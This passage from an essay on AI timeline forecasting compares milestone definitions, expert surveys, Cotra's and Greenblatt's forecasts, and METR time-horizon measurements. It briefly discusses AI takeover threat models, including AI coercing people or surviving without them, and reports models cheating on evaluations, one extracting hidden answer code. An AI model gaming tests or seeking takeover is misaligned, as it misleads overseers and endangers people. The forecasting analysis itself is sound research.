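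The examples in the survey would have strengthened this. People in the FAOL group first estimated dates for several occupations, while other respondents dated four tasks from a list of 39 before the HLMI question. Respondents placed two of the occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, later than any task on the list. They placed one of those tasks, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, later than HLMI. Together, the answers put the automation of the AI researcher's job after the arrival of machines that do every task better than people, which makes no sense if AI research consists of tasks.

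If the examples shaped the answers, people who happened to see harder ones should have given later dates. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2022, so anyone can check this. Until someone does, the best guess is that most of the gap comes from people picturing the work differently, since a small change in which tasks they imagine can move a hardest-task date by decades. The examples and some thinking about adoption probably add to the gap.

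According to Portfolio, the survey team says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. Adamczewski combined the answers to both 2023 questions into a single date, 2073. That is a reasonable way to use all the data, but if the groups were thinking of different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. A forecaster who wants to date the last task would do better to name a few candidates, such as surgery, and say whether they count.

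### AGI without the physical work

A definition of AGI can settle some of these questions in advance. For example, it could require AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That would exclude surgeons and bricklayers, but a single desk job in which AI fell short of that standard would still delay the date of AGI.

Suppose a panel of experts forecasts this milestone. They give an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and if it does, their median date for the milestone is 2050.

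The condition makes the median date earlier. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would give the condition an 80% chance of being met, and so would give AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2050, half of that 80%. Her unconditional median would be the year in which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%, and that year is after 2050.

The invented panel's date of 2050 and the 2042 that AI Impacts found for HLMI don't show that the panel expects slower progress. The HLMI question also covers physical tasks, which alone should make its date later, but the panel's definition sets a higher standard of skill, and the panel consists of different people. Real groups can differ a lot. For example, Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

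### From half of all tasks to 99%

Comparisons between surveys can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of who was asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people about several targets. In the summer of 2018, they approached people at random at three AI conferences and got 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of them at least as well as a typical person. For 90% and 99%, they also asked when a single, broadly capable system would be able to do this, rather than many narrow systems together.

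The table shows the median answers, in years from 2018.

| Target | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018, and expected it to reach 90% after 25 years and 99% after another 25. The short-term forecasts were 40% after five years and 60% after ten. At that pace, AI would have reached 99% after about 20 years rather than 50. Respondents evidently expected the remaining tasks to be much harder, and even the 99% milestone leaves out the hardest ones.

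In the median answers, requiring a single system adds 7.5 years at the 90% level and nothing at the 99% level, perhaps because respondents thought only a general system could do the last tasks anyway. But when the researchers fitted curves to the answers and combined them, the requirement added about six years at the 99% level.

Harder targets also have wider spreads. With many systems in both cases, the 10% and 90% dates are 23.5 years apart for half of all tasks and 74 years apart for 99% of them. Relative to the wait, though, the uncertainty doesn't grow. The 90% date is 5.7 times as far away as the 10% date for half of all tasks, and about 4 times as far away for 99%.

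A few respondents doubted that the harder targets were possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer of more than 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen people gave such an answer for the two 99% targets, compared with only five for half of all tasks.

The forecasts are old, and their dates depend on who was surveyed. People at the conference on human-level AI gave shorter timelines than people at the two more general conferences. The pattern across targets is more useful than the dates, because each respondent answered all five questions with the same view of AI.

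### Scores between an average and a minimum

A forecaster can also give weak areas extra weight without letting the weakest one alone determine the result. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores a model by averaging its results across areas of cognitive ability. An average lets great strength in one area offset a serious weakness in another, so a later proposal for a coherence-based score gives weak areas more weight.

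Mathematicians have a family of averages that does this. For scores *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the generalised mean is

*M* = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *xₙ*ᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

This is the ordinary average when *p* = 1. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity.

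A hypothetical model is tested in ten areas of ability. It scores 90% in eight of them, 50% in another and 5% in the last (learning from experience, for example). The table shows its overall score under four rules for combining these results, and how that score changes if its developers improve either its strong areas or its weakest one.

| | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
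|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.5% | 63.6% | 32.4% | 5% |
| Eight strong areas rise to 100% | 85.5% | 69.2% | 33.3% | 5% |
| Weakest area rises from 5% to 25% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 67.2% | 25% |

The same model is more than three-quarters of the way to AGI by the average of its scores, but less than a third of the way by their harmonic mean. The choice of measure also changes which improvements matter most. Perfecting the model's strong areas adds eight points to the average and about one to the harmonic mean. Improving its weakest area adds only two points to the average but more than doubles the harmonic mean.

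If the target is 80%, the model with perfect strong areas has already passed it on the average, even though it has barely begun to learn from experience. On the harmonic mean, the original model would reach 80% only when its weakest area rose to about 62%. If the target is 100%, all four rules give the same date, because none of them reaches 100% until every area does. The average may then stay just below the target for years.

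Rules that emphasise weak areas have a practical drawback, because they depend most on the scores that are hardest to measure well. Suppose a slightly different test had put the invented model's weakest area at 1% instead of 5%. The model's average would hardly change, but its harmonic mean would fall from 32% to 9%. A score of zero in that area would make both the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the model was at everything else.

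## The case for forecasting the point where AI speeds up AI research

If people still do a tenth of the work on a project, it can run at most ten times as fast as before. That limit is a reason to care about the last task to be automated, but at ten times the speed, an AI company would get through a decade of research in a year while it still needed its researchers. In practice the limit would be lower, because experiments take time too. If experiments that nobody can speed up account for another three tenths of the original time, research runs only 2.5 times as fast. Even so, anyone who plans around the last task may be planning for an event that comes after much of the change.

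The date when AI masters the last task also depends on when AI starts to speed up research. Suppose AI would master the last task in 20 years at today's pace, but after 4 years progress becomes five times as fast. The remaining 16 years of work then take 3.2 years, so AI masters the task after 7.2 years in total. If the acceleration starts a year later, the total is 8.0 years, a delay of 0.8 years. If the task is instead a year harder, taking 21 years at today's pace, the delay is only 0.2 years. Even a forecaster who cares only about the last task should therefore spend most of her effort on forecasting when the acceleration starts.

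This conclusion holds only if AI more than doubles the pace of AI progress. If progress becomes *s* times as fast, starting the speed-up a year later delays the last task by 1 − 1/*s* years, while adding a year of work at the original pace delays it by 1/*s* years. The two delays are equal when *s* is 2, so someone who expects a smaller speed-up would learn more from studying the last task.

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year in Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that beats the world's leading expert in every domain, and 2.5% for AI that could survive without people. The main way she could see AI beating every expert by December was for companies to automate AI research around the middle of the year, making progress extremely fast. AI at roughly that level might then work out how to sustain itself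 with the ten thousand or so humanoid robots that manufacturers currently produce. So she thought the other two milestones were unlikely in 2026 largely because she thought automated AI research was unlikely.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose a target of this kind in 2021, before today's models existed. His *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* focused on AI that can essentially automate everything people do to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and wanted to know when it would arrive because the world could then start to change radically. In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, which collects his essays on the subject, he argues that automating science and technology could make productivity explode.

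Karnofsky's wording leaves open how much faster science has to go. AI that raised the pace by 5% might satisfy it, though he clearly had something closer to a hundredfold increase in mind. The wording also includes the word "all", so if clinical trials turned out to be necessary and only people could run them, PASTA might not arrive until years after AI had transformed the rest of research. Cotra's scheme avoids both problems by comparing what people and AIs could each do without the other.

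### Cotra's six milestones

In the Planned Obsolescence essay that introduces adequacy, parity and supremacy, Cotra compares what an industry would lose without its people and without its machines. Farming would lose all its output without people, but she guesses that farmers using medieval tools would also lose well over 90% of their yield. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

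Her milestones are easiest to compare on a single scale. Let *P* be the pace of research with people alone, *A* the pace with AIs alone, and *T* the pace with both working together.

- AI reaches adequacy when *A* rises above zero.
- Losing the AIs costs *T* − *P* and losing the people costs *T* − *A*, so AI reaches parity when *A* exceeds *P*. In other words, AIs alone would make faster progress than people alone.
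- AI reaches supremacy when *A* exceeds *T*, at which point people only slow the work down.

Cotra thinks AI research probably hasn't reached adequacy. She expects that if AI agents had to take over all of it today, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing a lot of terrible code might still advance the field slightly over several years. Adequacy may well pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand over their research as soon as AIs could barely manage it.

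She applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI systems, including chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power plants. She chose these two fields because she expects them to set the pace for all the others.

She expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research soon because agents can already work for long periods, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them. She estimates that getting from adequacy to parity will take a couple of years, based on little more than her impression of how fast AI is improving. She expects supremacy a year after parity because AIs would by then amount to millions of extra researchers.

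For AI production, she expects the AIs that emerge from automated research to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. They could then learn to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors, and the main remaining work would be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to control. This is the boldest step in her scheme, because someone can accept all her research dates and still think that building and deploying those machines would take decades.

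Once AI reached supremacy in production, it would outdo people at any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, such as launching something into space or generating energy. Cotra thinks that every country would rely entirely on an automated military by then, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Anyone who hopes to prevent a takeover needs to forecast a much earlier milestone.

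### How much slower may research become?

Forecasters have used several cut-offs for "full automation" that fall between parity and supremacy. Cotra's earlier definition required that research lose less than 25% of its speed if the people left. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on easily checked software tasks, allows a loss of about 5%. The table shows how fast AIs would have to work alone to meet each definition, with the speed of people working alone set to 1.

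| Milestone | If AI and people together work at a pace of 2 | If they work at a pace of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | above 0 | above 0 |
| Parity | above 1 | above 1 |
| Slowdown of less than 25% | above 1.5 | above 7.5 |
| Slowdown of about 5% | about 1.9 | about 9.5 |
| Supremacy | above 2 | above 10 |

Cotra describes her 25% definition as somewhat beyond parity. That description fits if AI has doubled the pace of research. But if AI has made research ten times as fast, AIs have to work 7.5 times as fast as people alone to meet the definition. Parity requires them only to be faster than people. Moving from 25% to 5% raises the required speed by about a quarter in both columns.

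Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for full automation. AI that meets his stricter definition, full automation, has also reached parity, except in the unusual case where it barely helps people. His forecasts therefore imply that if parity arrives by the end of 2028, there is a nearly 90% chance that full automation does too. He evidently expects a short wait between the two, at least if parity comes early, so the choice between parity and a 5% slowdown hardly affects his forecast. It would matter more to someone who expected research to speed up only a little at parity, because the wait would be longer.

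Forecasters can easily slip from one definition to another. Under the 25% definition, Cotra imagined people setting broad goals, each worth several years of one person's work, for teams of thousands of AI agents. Soon afterwards, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she described the same forecast as one for AIs handling all the ideas and their implementation, with "no humans necessary". Her probability for the end of 2026 was 10% both times. She may have meant the later wording only as shorthand, but people who read different essays could come away with different ideas of what she was predicting. She also wrote that automating research would take a surprising amount of progress in judgement and creativity, where AI still seemed worse than human researchers. She thought it was much more likely to happen in the next three or five years than in 2026.

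### Cotra's dates and Greenblatt's

Greenblatt used Cotra's notion of parity when he updated his forecasts in spring 2026, so their medians are unusually easy to compare.

| Milestone | Cotra | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | early 2030 | early 2031 |
| Parity in physical production | mid 2032 | late 2034, including the ability to win wars |

Their research milestones are nearly the same, though Greenblatt's is more exact. AI reaches his when the leading company would be better off firing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. A company that fired only its researchers might still have managers who could help the AIs when they got stuck, and his definition rules that out.

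The production milestones differ more. Greenblatt adds strategy, tactics and military logistics, as well as research in fields such as biotechnology and cyber-offence. These additions should make his date later. He also allows a short period for people to repurpose robots and factories once the AI is good enough, which makes his milestone slightly easier to meet. His published figures don't show how much of the difference of more than two years comes from including war. Some of it probably comes from his later date for research parity, because both forecasters expect AI research to help automate physical work.

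A difference of one year in their research dates is small compared with their uncertainty. Greenblatt's 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 falls more than two years before his own median. He had recently raised his chance of full automation by that date from about 15%, and then moved somewhat towards longer timelines in the week before he published. It would be a mistake to look for a deep disagreement behind the single year. (Subtracting one person's medians to find the wait between milestones is a mistake for a different reason, as his own figures for TED-AI showed.)

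### Automated Coder and TED-AI

The AI Futures Project's milestone, Automated Coder, is roughly parity for software engineering alone, meaning that the company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI. This should come before parity in AI research as a whole, because the company may still need its researchers to decide what is worth building. Greenblatt's chart does give Automated Coder the higher probability in every year, as one of his readers noticed.

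Greenblatt's own informal trials suggest why. He set up AI agents to work almost alone on two very large software projects, and they completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, which involved improving something people had already optimised well, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding ideas and at deciding which ones deserved more time. He thinks AI is at least several years away from matching the best people's judgement about expensive experiments. But he also thinks AI could speed up research a great deal without matching it, because much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, and very fast engineers with mediocre taste could do a lot of that work.

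A reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast objected that no company will ever face the choice in the definition of Automated Coder. The reader argued that imagining this choice doesn't help two people who disagree about whether AI has reached the milestone, since either option would probably ruin the company. The choice becomes easy only when the human engineers have almost nothing left to do, long after AI has reached the milestone. A member of the project admitted these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse, and asked whether the reader had a better idea.

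Another reader suggested using the point when a company's AI spending reaches some fraction of its payroll. Anyone with access to the accounts could check that. But spending depends on prices, so after a price cut a company might spend half as much on AI while relying on it more than before.

The objection applies equally to parity in AI research, which also depends on a mass dismissal that nobody will carry out. Companies could get some evidence by taking AI away from a few teams for a month and running a few projects without people. The projects without people would still lead companies to underestimate how much they need people, because the AIs would use tools and ideas that people elsewhere in the company had just produced. At best, the evidence would probably give a range of dates within which AI reached parity.

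A range of dates is good enough if it is narrow, and it will be narrow if AI progress is fast around the milestone. A disagreement between the two main forecasters at the AI Futures Project provides a test. Kokotajlo thinks Automated Coder requires an 80% time horizon of one year, whereas Lifland's median estimate is 125 years. Lifland attributes much of the gap to different views about how reliable the AI has to be and how to count the length of tasks that many people share, so they partly disagree about what the milestone involves. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon would take 31 months to grow 125-fold. In the project's model, where doublings get faster, raising the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the milestone by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029.

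TED-AI, a later milestone, requires AI to match top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. One reader complained that this definition is useless until someone defines "virtually". The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light, where reaching 99% is much harder than 98%. The comparison assumes that the last cognitive tasks are far harder than the ones before them, and if they aren't, the vagueness makes little difference to the forecast.

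Forecasters have tried to make the milestone stricter. Greenblatt worries that the AI Futures Project's definition is weaker than intended, so he adds the requirement that an employer prefer the AI to the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research, excluding physical work. In her January forecasts, Cotra required AI to achieve ambitious long-term goals in any domain better than the leading expert, at a similar cost and speed. Her definition omits the qualifier "virtually", so it is a hardest-task milestone. A single AI system would have to be better at physics than Einstein and at statecraft than Kissinger.

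### Milestones that companies declare for themselves

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

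The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gives only a 43% probability for a stricter version of the intern milestone, which requires an "autonomous" system. The announcement is public, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether it satisfies the wording. If people can't agree on whether an intern has arrived, they may have the same argument about the researcher in 2028. OpenAI's target is also not a forecast of research parity two years before Cotra's median, because a company could have a system that does one researcher's job and still lose more by firing all its people than by giving up its AI.

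Google DeepMind has its own thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates machine-learning research. Its document on the Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached, and FutureSearch puts the chance that the company will report crossing one before the end of 2027 at about 31%. Companies choose and grade the tests behind such announcements themselves, and their incentives differ. A company that has promised investors an automated researcher benefits from declaring success, while one that has promised extra safeguards above a threshold can avoid adding them by finding that its model falls short.

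The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's forecasts, with dates like 2027 and 2028, as the most extreme among AI developers. In its essay on Anthropic's prediction, Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making one, but wishes the prediction had been more precise and had come with intermediate ones. OpenAI's prediction of an intern was an intermediate one. Outsiders would have learned more from it if OpenAI had first published a test that others could run.

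### AI that could survive without people

Cotra has also proposed a milestone that is harder to interpret loosely: AI is self-sufficient when the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. She complains that readers tune out phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" and interpret them very differently, whereas they can fairly easily picture a world with nobody left to repair the power lines.

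The AIs would have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips they run on. They might at first run more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips and build new data centres. They would also need new science to keep growing, since existing sources of energy and materials would run short. Cotra chose this target because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

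Unlike TED-AI, this milestone depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them all, it might not survive the loss of those people. Cotra sees this dependence as an advantage. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, and anyone who disagrees with that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. But she expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

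The milestone of barely self-sufficient AI is close to that of adequacy in AI production, because in both cases the work can continue at some pace without people. In January 2026 she thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. That fits her later median forecast of mid-2032 for parity in production.

Timothy B. Lee, Cotra's opponent in Asterisk, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. He could accept most of what she believes about AI research, because his doubts are mainly about the robots. According to Cotra, he had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. About six years earlier, he had reported on small delivery robots on a university campus, which worked so well that he expected them to be everywhere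 soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't common. He suspects this is because of repairs, the need for human help and thin profits, rather than a missing breakthrough.

Lee thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones, and that a robot that needs repairs every few days is no substitute for a body that lasts for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable copies. Cotra thinks the robots' poor "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and she asked Lee whether they should then simply extrapolate the growth in robot production.

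If manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, double production every year and never lose one, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. Reaching 100 million would take a little over 13 years. Cotra speaks of needing millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, so this rate would be fast enough for her but too slow for Lee's lower figure. Lee agrees that growth is fairly predictable once production has taken off, but he worries more about repairs, which this calculation leaves out. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives two reasons why the present trend may not last. Production is growing from a tiny base, and most buyers currently want humanoid robots for research or marketing. Even so, production is growing faster than it did for many other goods at a similar stage.

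Lee's other doubt concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could recover the rest by reading and experimenting. She also thinks very capable AI might use tiny self-replicating machines based on biology instead of humanoid robots. Lee doesn't rule that out, but suspects such machines would take decades to develop.

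Cotra and Lee disagree less about weaker milestones. Cotra asked about an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee expected a society run this way to be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would need tens of millions of people. For many jobs, a robot could do 99% of the work but someone would still have to be on site for the rest, even if the site is a mine in Chile. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, and she wants someone to map the whole industry and track how that number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over might be able to coerce or persuade enough people long before it could do all their jobs itself.

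## The case for forecasting a level on a measured trend

No AI company will fire all its researchers to test whether AI has reached parity, and forecasters disagree about what counts as "every task". Forecasting a level on a measured trend avoids both problems. If a forecaster predicts a 50% time horizon of 160 hours by the end of next year, even people who disagree with her on other questions can look up the result. Before then, they can use each new model's measured time horizon to check whether she is on course.

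The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included many numerical predictions that could later be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026. An event that the scenario put two years after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%. The grade depends somewhat on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while the median individual prediction was at 84%. A 2025 forecast that AI would master the last task in 2045 cannot yet be graded in a comparable way.

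Most forecasters who extrapolate a trend use METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because a benchmark score alone is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each one as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times,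 it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If *H* is the 50% time horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

odds of success = (*H* ÷ *t*)ᵏ

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *H*, and *k* sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. METR's time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview are at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *k* is about 0.84, and the model should complete about 64% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks.

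The same curve gives a 99% time horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. So a forecaster who needs near-perfect reliability has to rely on a part of the curve that nobody has measured well.

The other end of the curve is uncertain too. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), and soon afterwards it described the larger collection as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays The Decoder's report, gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers almost 11 months of progress. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable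 with its current tasks.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem and it helps to remember earlier attempts.

### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR published several doubling times with its January update. The table shows the calculated time it would take to get from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, if each doubling time stayed constant.

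| Models included | Doubling time | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 45 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 20 months |

The choice of starting year moves the date by two years. The longest window has the most data, but much of it comes from models nobody would now use as agents. The shortest covers so few models that a couple of unusually good ones can change the slope. Many forecasters therefore settle on a doubling time of about four months. Kokotajlo uses 4 and Lifland 4.5, and Lifland thinks the difference reflects how much weight each gives to a partial return to the older, slower trend. In the AI Futures Project's model, that half-month difference alone moves Automated Coder from June to October 2028.

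METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects the S-shaped curve that Ge and colleagues prefer because it sees no sign of a slowdown. When all the data come from the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling a lot.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tests public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse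 on work that needed judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The new tasks extend the range of work METR can measure, but the judgement tasks show that its measure still covers only some of what AI researchers do.

### Measurement choices that move a date

The trend must start from a current model's measured time horizon, which depends on several choices, including the success rate and how to treat cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimates of the model's 50% time horizon range from 11.3 hours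 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating attempts are scored.

The choice of tasks matters about as much. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put time horizons on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times METR's. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he thinks one well above 100 is plausible. An agent can write its own tests for such tasks and keep fixing whatever fails them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

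Measured time horizons also depend on which people are timed. METR's contractors haven't worked on the project before they start a task. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* suggests that someone who knows the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, the measured time horizons would be ten times too long for an employer who wants to replace experienced staff.

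The next table converts these ratios into months. The last column is arithmetic, with a constant doubling time of four months.

| Choice | Ratio between horizons | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% (Claude Mythos Preview) | at least 5.2 | at least 9 months |
| Scoring of cheating (GPT-5.6 Sol) | over 24 | at least 18 months |
| Easily checked software tasks instead of METR's | about 20 | about 17 months |
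| Experienced staff instead of newcomers | up to 10 | up to 13 months |

These shifts apply only if the required time horizon stays the same. Suppose a forecaster requires one working year on METR's tasks and then switches to Greenblatt's easier ones. If she still requires one year, her date moves 17 months earlier. But she might reasonably decide that one year on METR's tasks corresponds to 20 years on the easier ones, and then her date wouldn't move. A forecaster can get the wrong date by taking today's level from one set of tasks and the requirement from another.

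Cheating is harder to correct for, since models differ in how often they do it. If newer models cheat more and some of that cheating goes undetected, the measured trend will be too steep.

The choice of success rate can also change the slope of the trend. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on its own tasks, but OpenAI's internal data suggest that the two can grow at different rates. The November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes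 to 16, a rate at which it would take 19 months to double. Two points per curve are far too few for a reliable estimate, especially as both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the example shows how agents can improve quickly on difficult tasks while remaining almost as unreliable as before on short ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar complaint about real research work. Forecasters sometimes infer a model's time horizon from its ECI score. At 80% success, Naam finds that these inferred horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Either factor corresponds to 20 months or more of progress. Greenblatt had put the gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal work at a factor of only 2 or 3. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Naam starts from an extrapolation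 from another index rather than a measurement by METR, but the difference is too large to ignore.

### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

A forecaster who wants to know when AI will take over software engineering also needs to say what level on the trend would be enough. Lifland and Jurkovic tried two methods of setting that level in 2025. Their full definition of a superhuman coder requires AI that lets a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best research engineer.

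The first method extended METR's trend to the required time horizon. It then added a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and made a small correction because companies' internal models are better than their public ones.

Their second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that models and people both take for a continuous score. They left out two of its seven tasks, one because a model could do well by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human experts. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. A model that saturates RE-Bench would still lack abilities that real work requires, so they estimated how many months each missing ability would take at the 2024 pace of progress.

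| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians (arithmetic) | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

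The sums show where the disagreement comes from, but they aren't forecasts, because adding medians understates a total with long tails and the model also lets AI shorten the wait by speeding up research. All the forecasters could look up the same RE-Bench scores. Those from FutureSearch expected the gap in task length to close sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but they expected the other gaps to take much longer. Their median for a superhuman coder by this method was 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027.

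Lifland and Jurkovic admit that they estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than the one in task length. This is the main weakness of forecasting from a measured level: the benchmark provides a solid starting point, but most of the forecast time after that point is based on judgement. In May 2025, a month after he published the original forecasts, Lifland revised both methods in response to feedback, and his medians moved from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030.

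The AI Futures Project's later model is less direct. It uses the required time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then forecasts when a company will have that much. Kokotajlo's median date moved by more than a year in early 2026, but his lower requirement explains only about six months of that. The project had also switched to METR's new collection of tasks, added newly tested models and shortened the doubling time.

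The shorter doubling time probably mattered most. Going from an 80% time horizon of three hours to one of three working years takes about 11 doublings. Those take 60 months at the old rate of 5.5 months per doubling and 44 months at Kokotajlo's new rate of 4, a difference of 16 months. Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the project reports no cut in his requirement. So most of the revision came from measurements, and less of it came from one forecaster being impressed with a new model.

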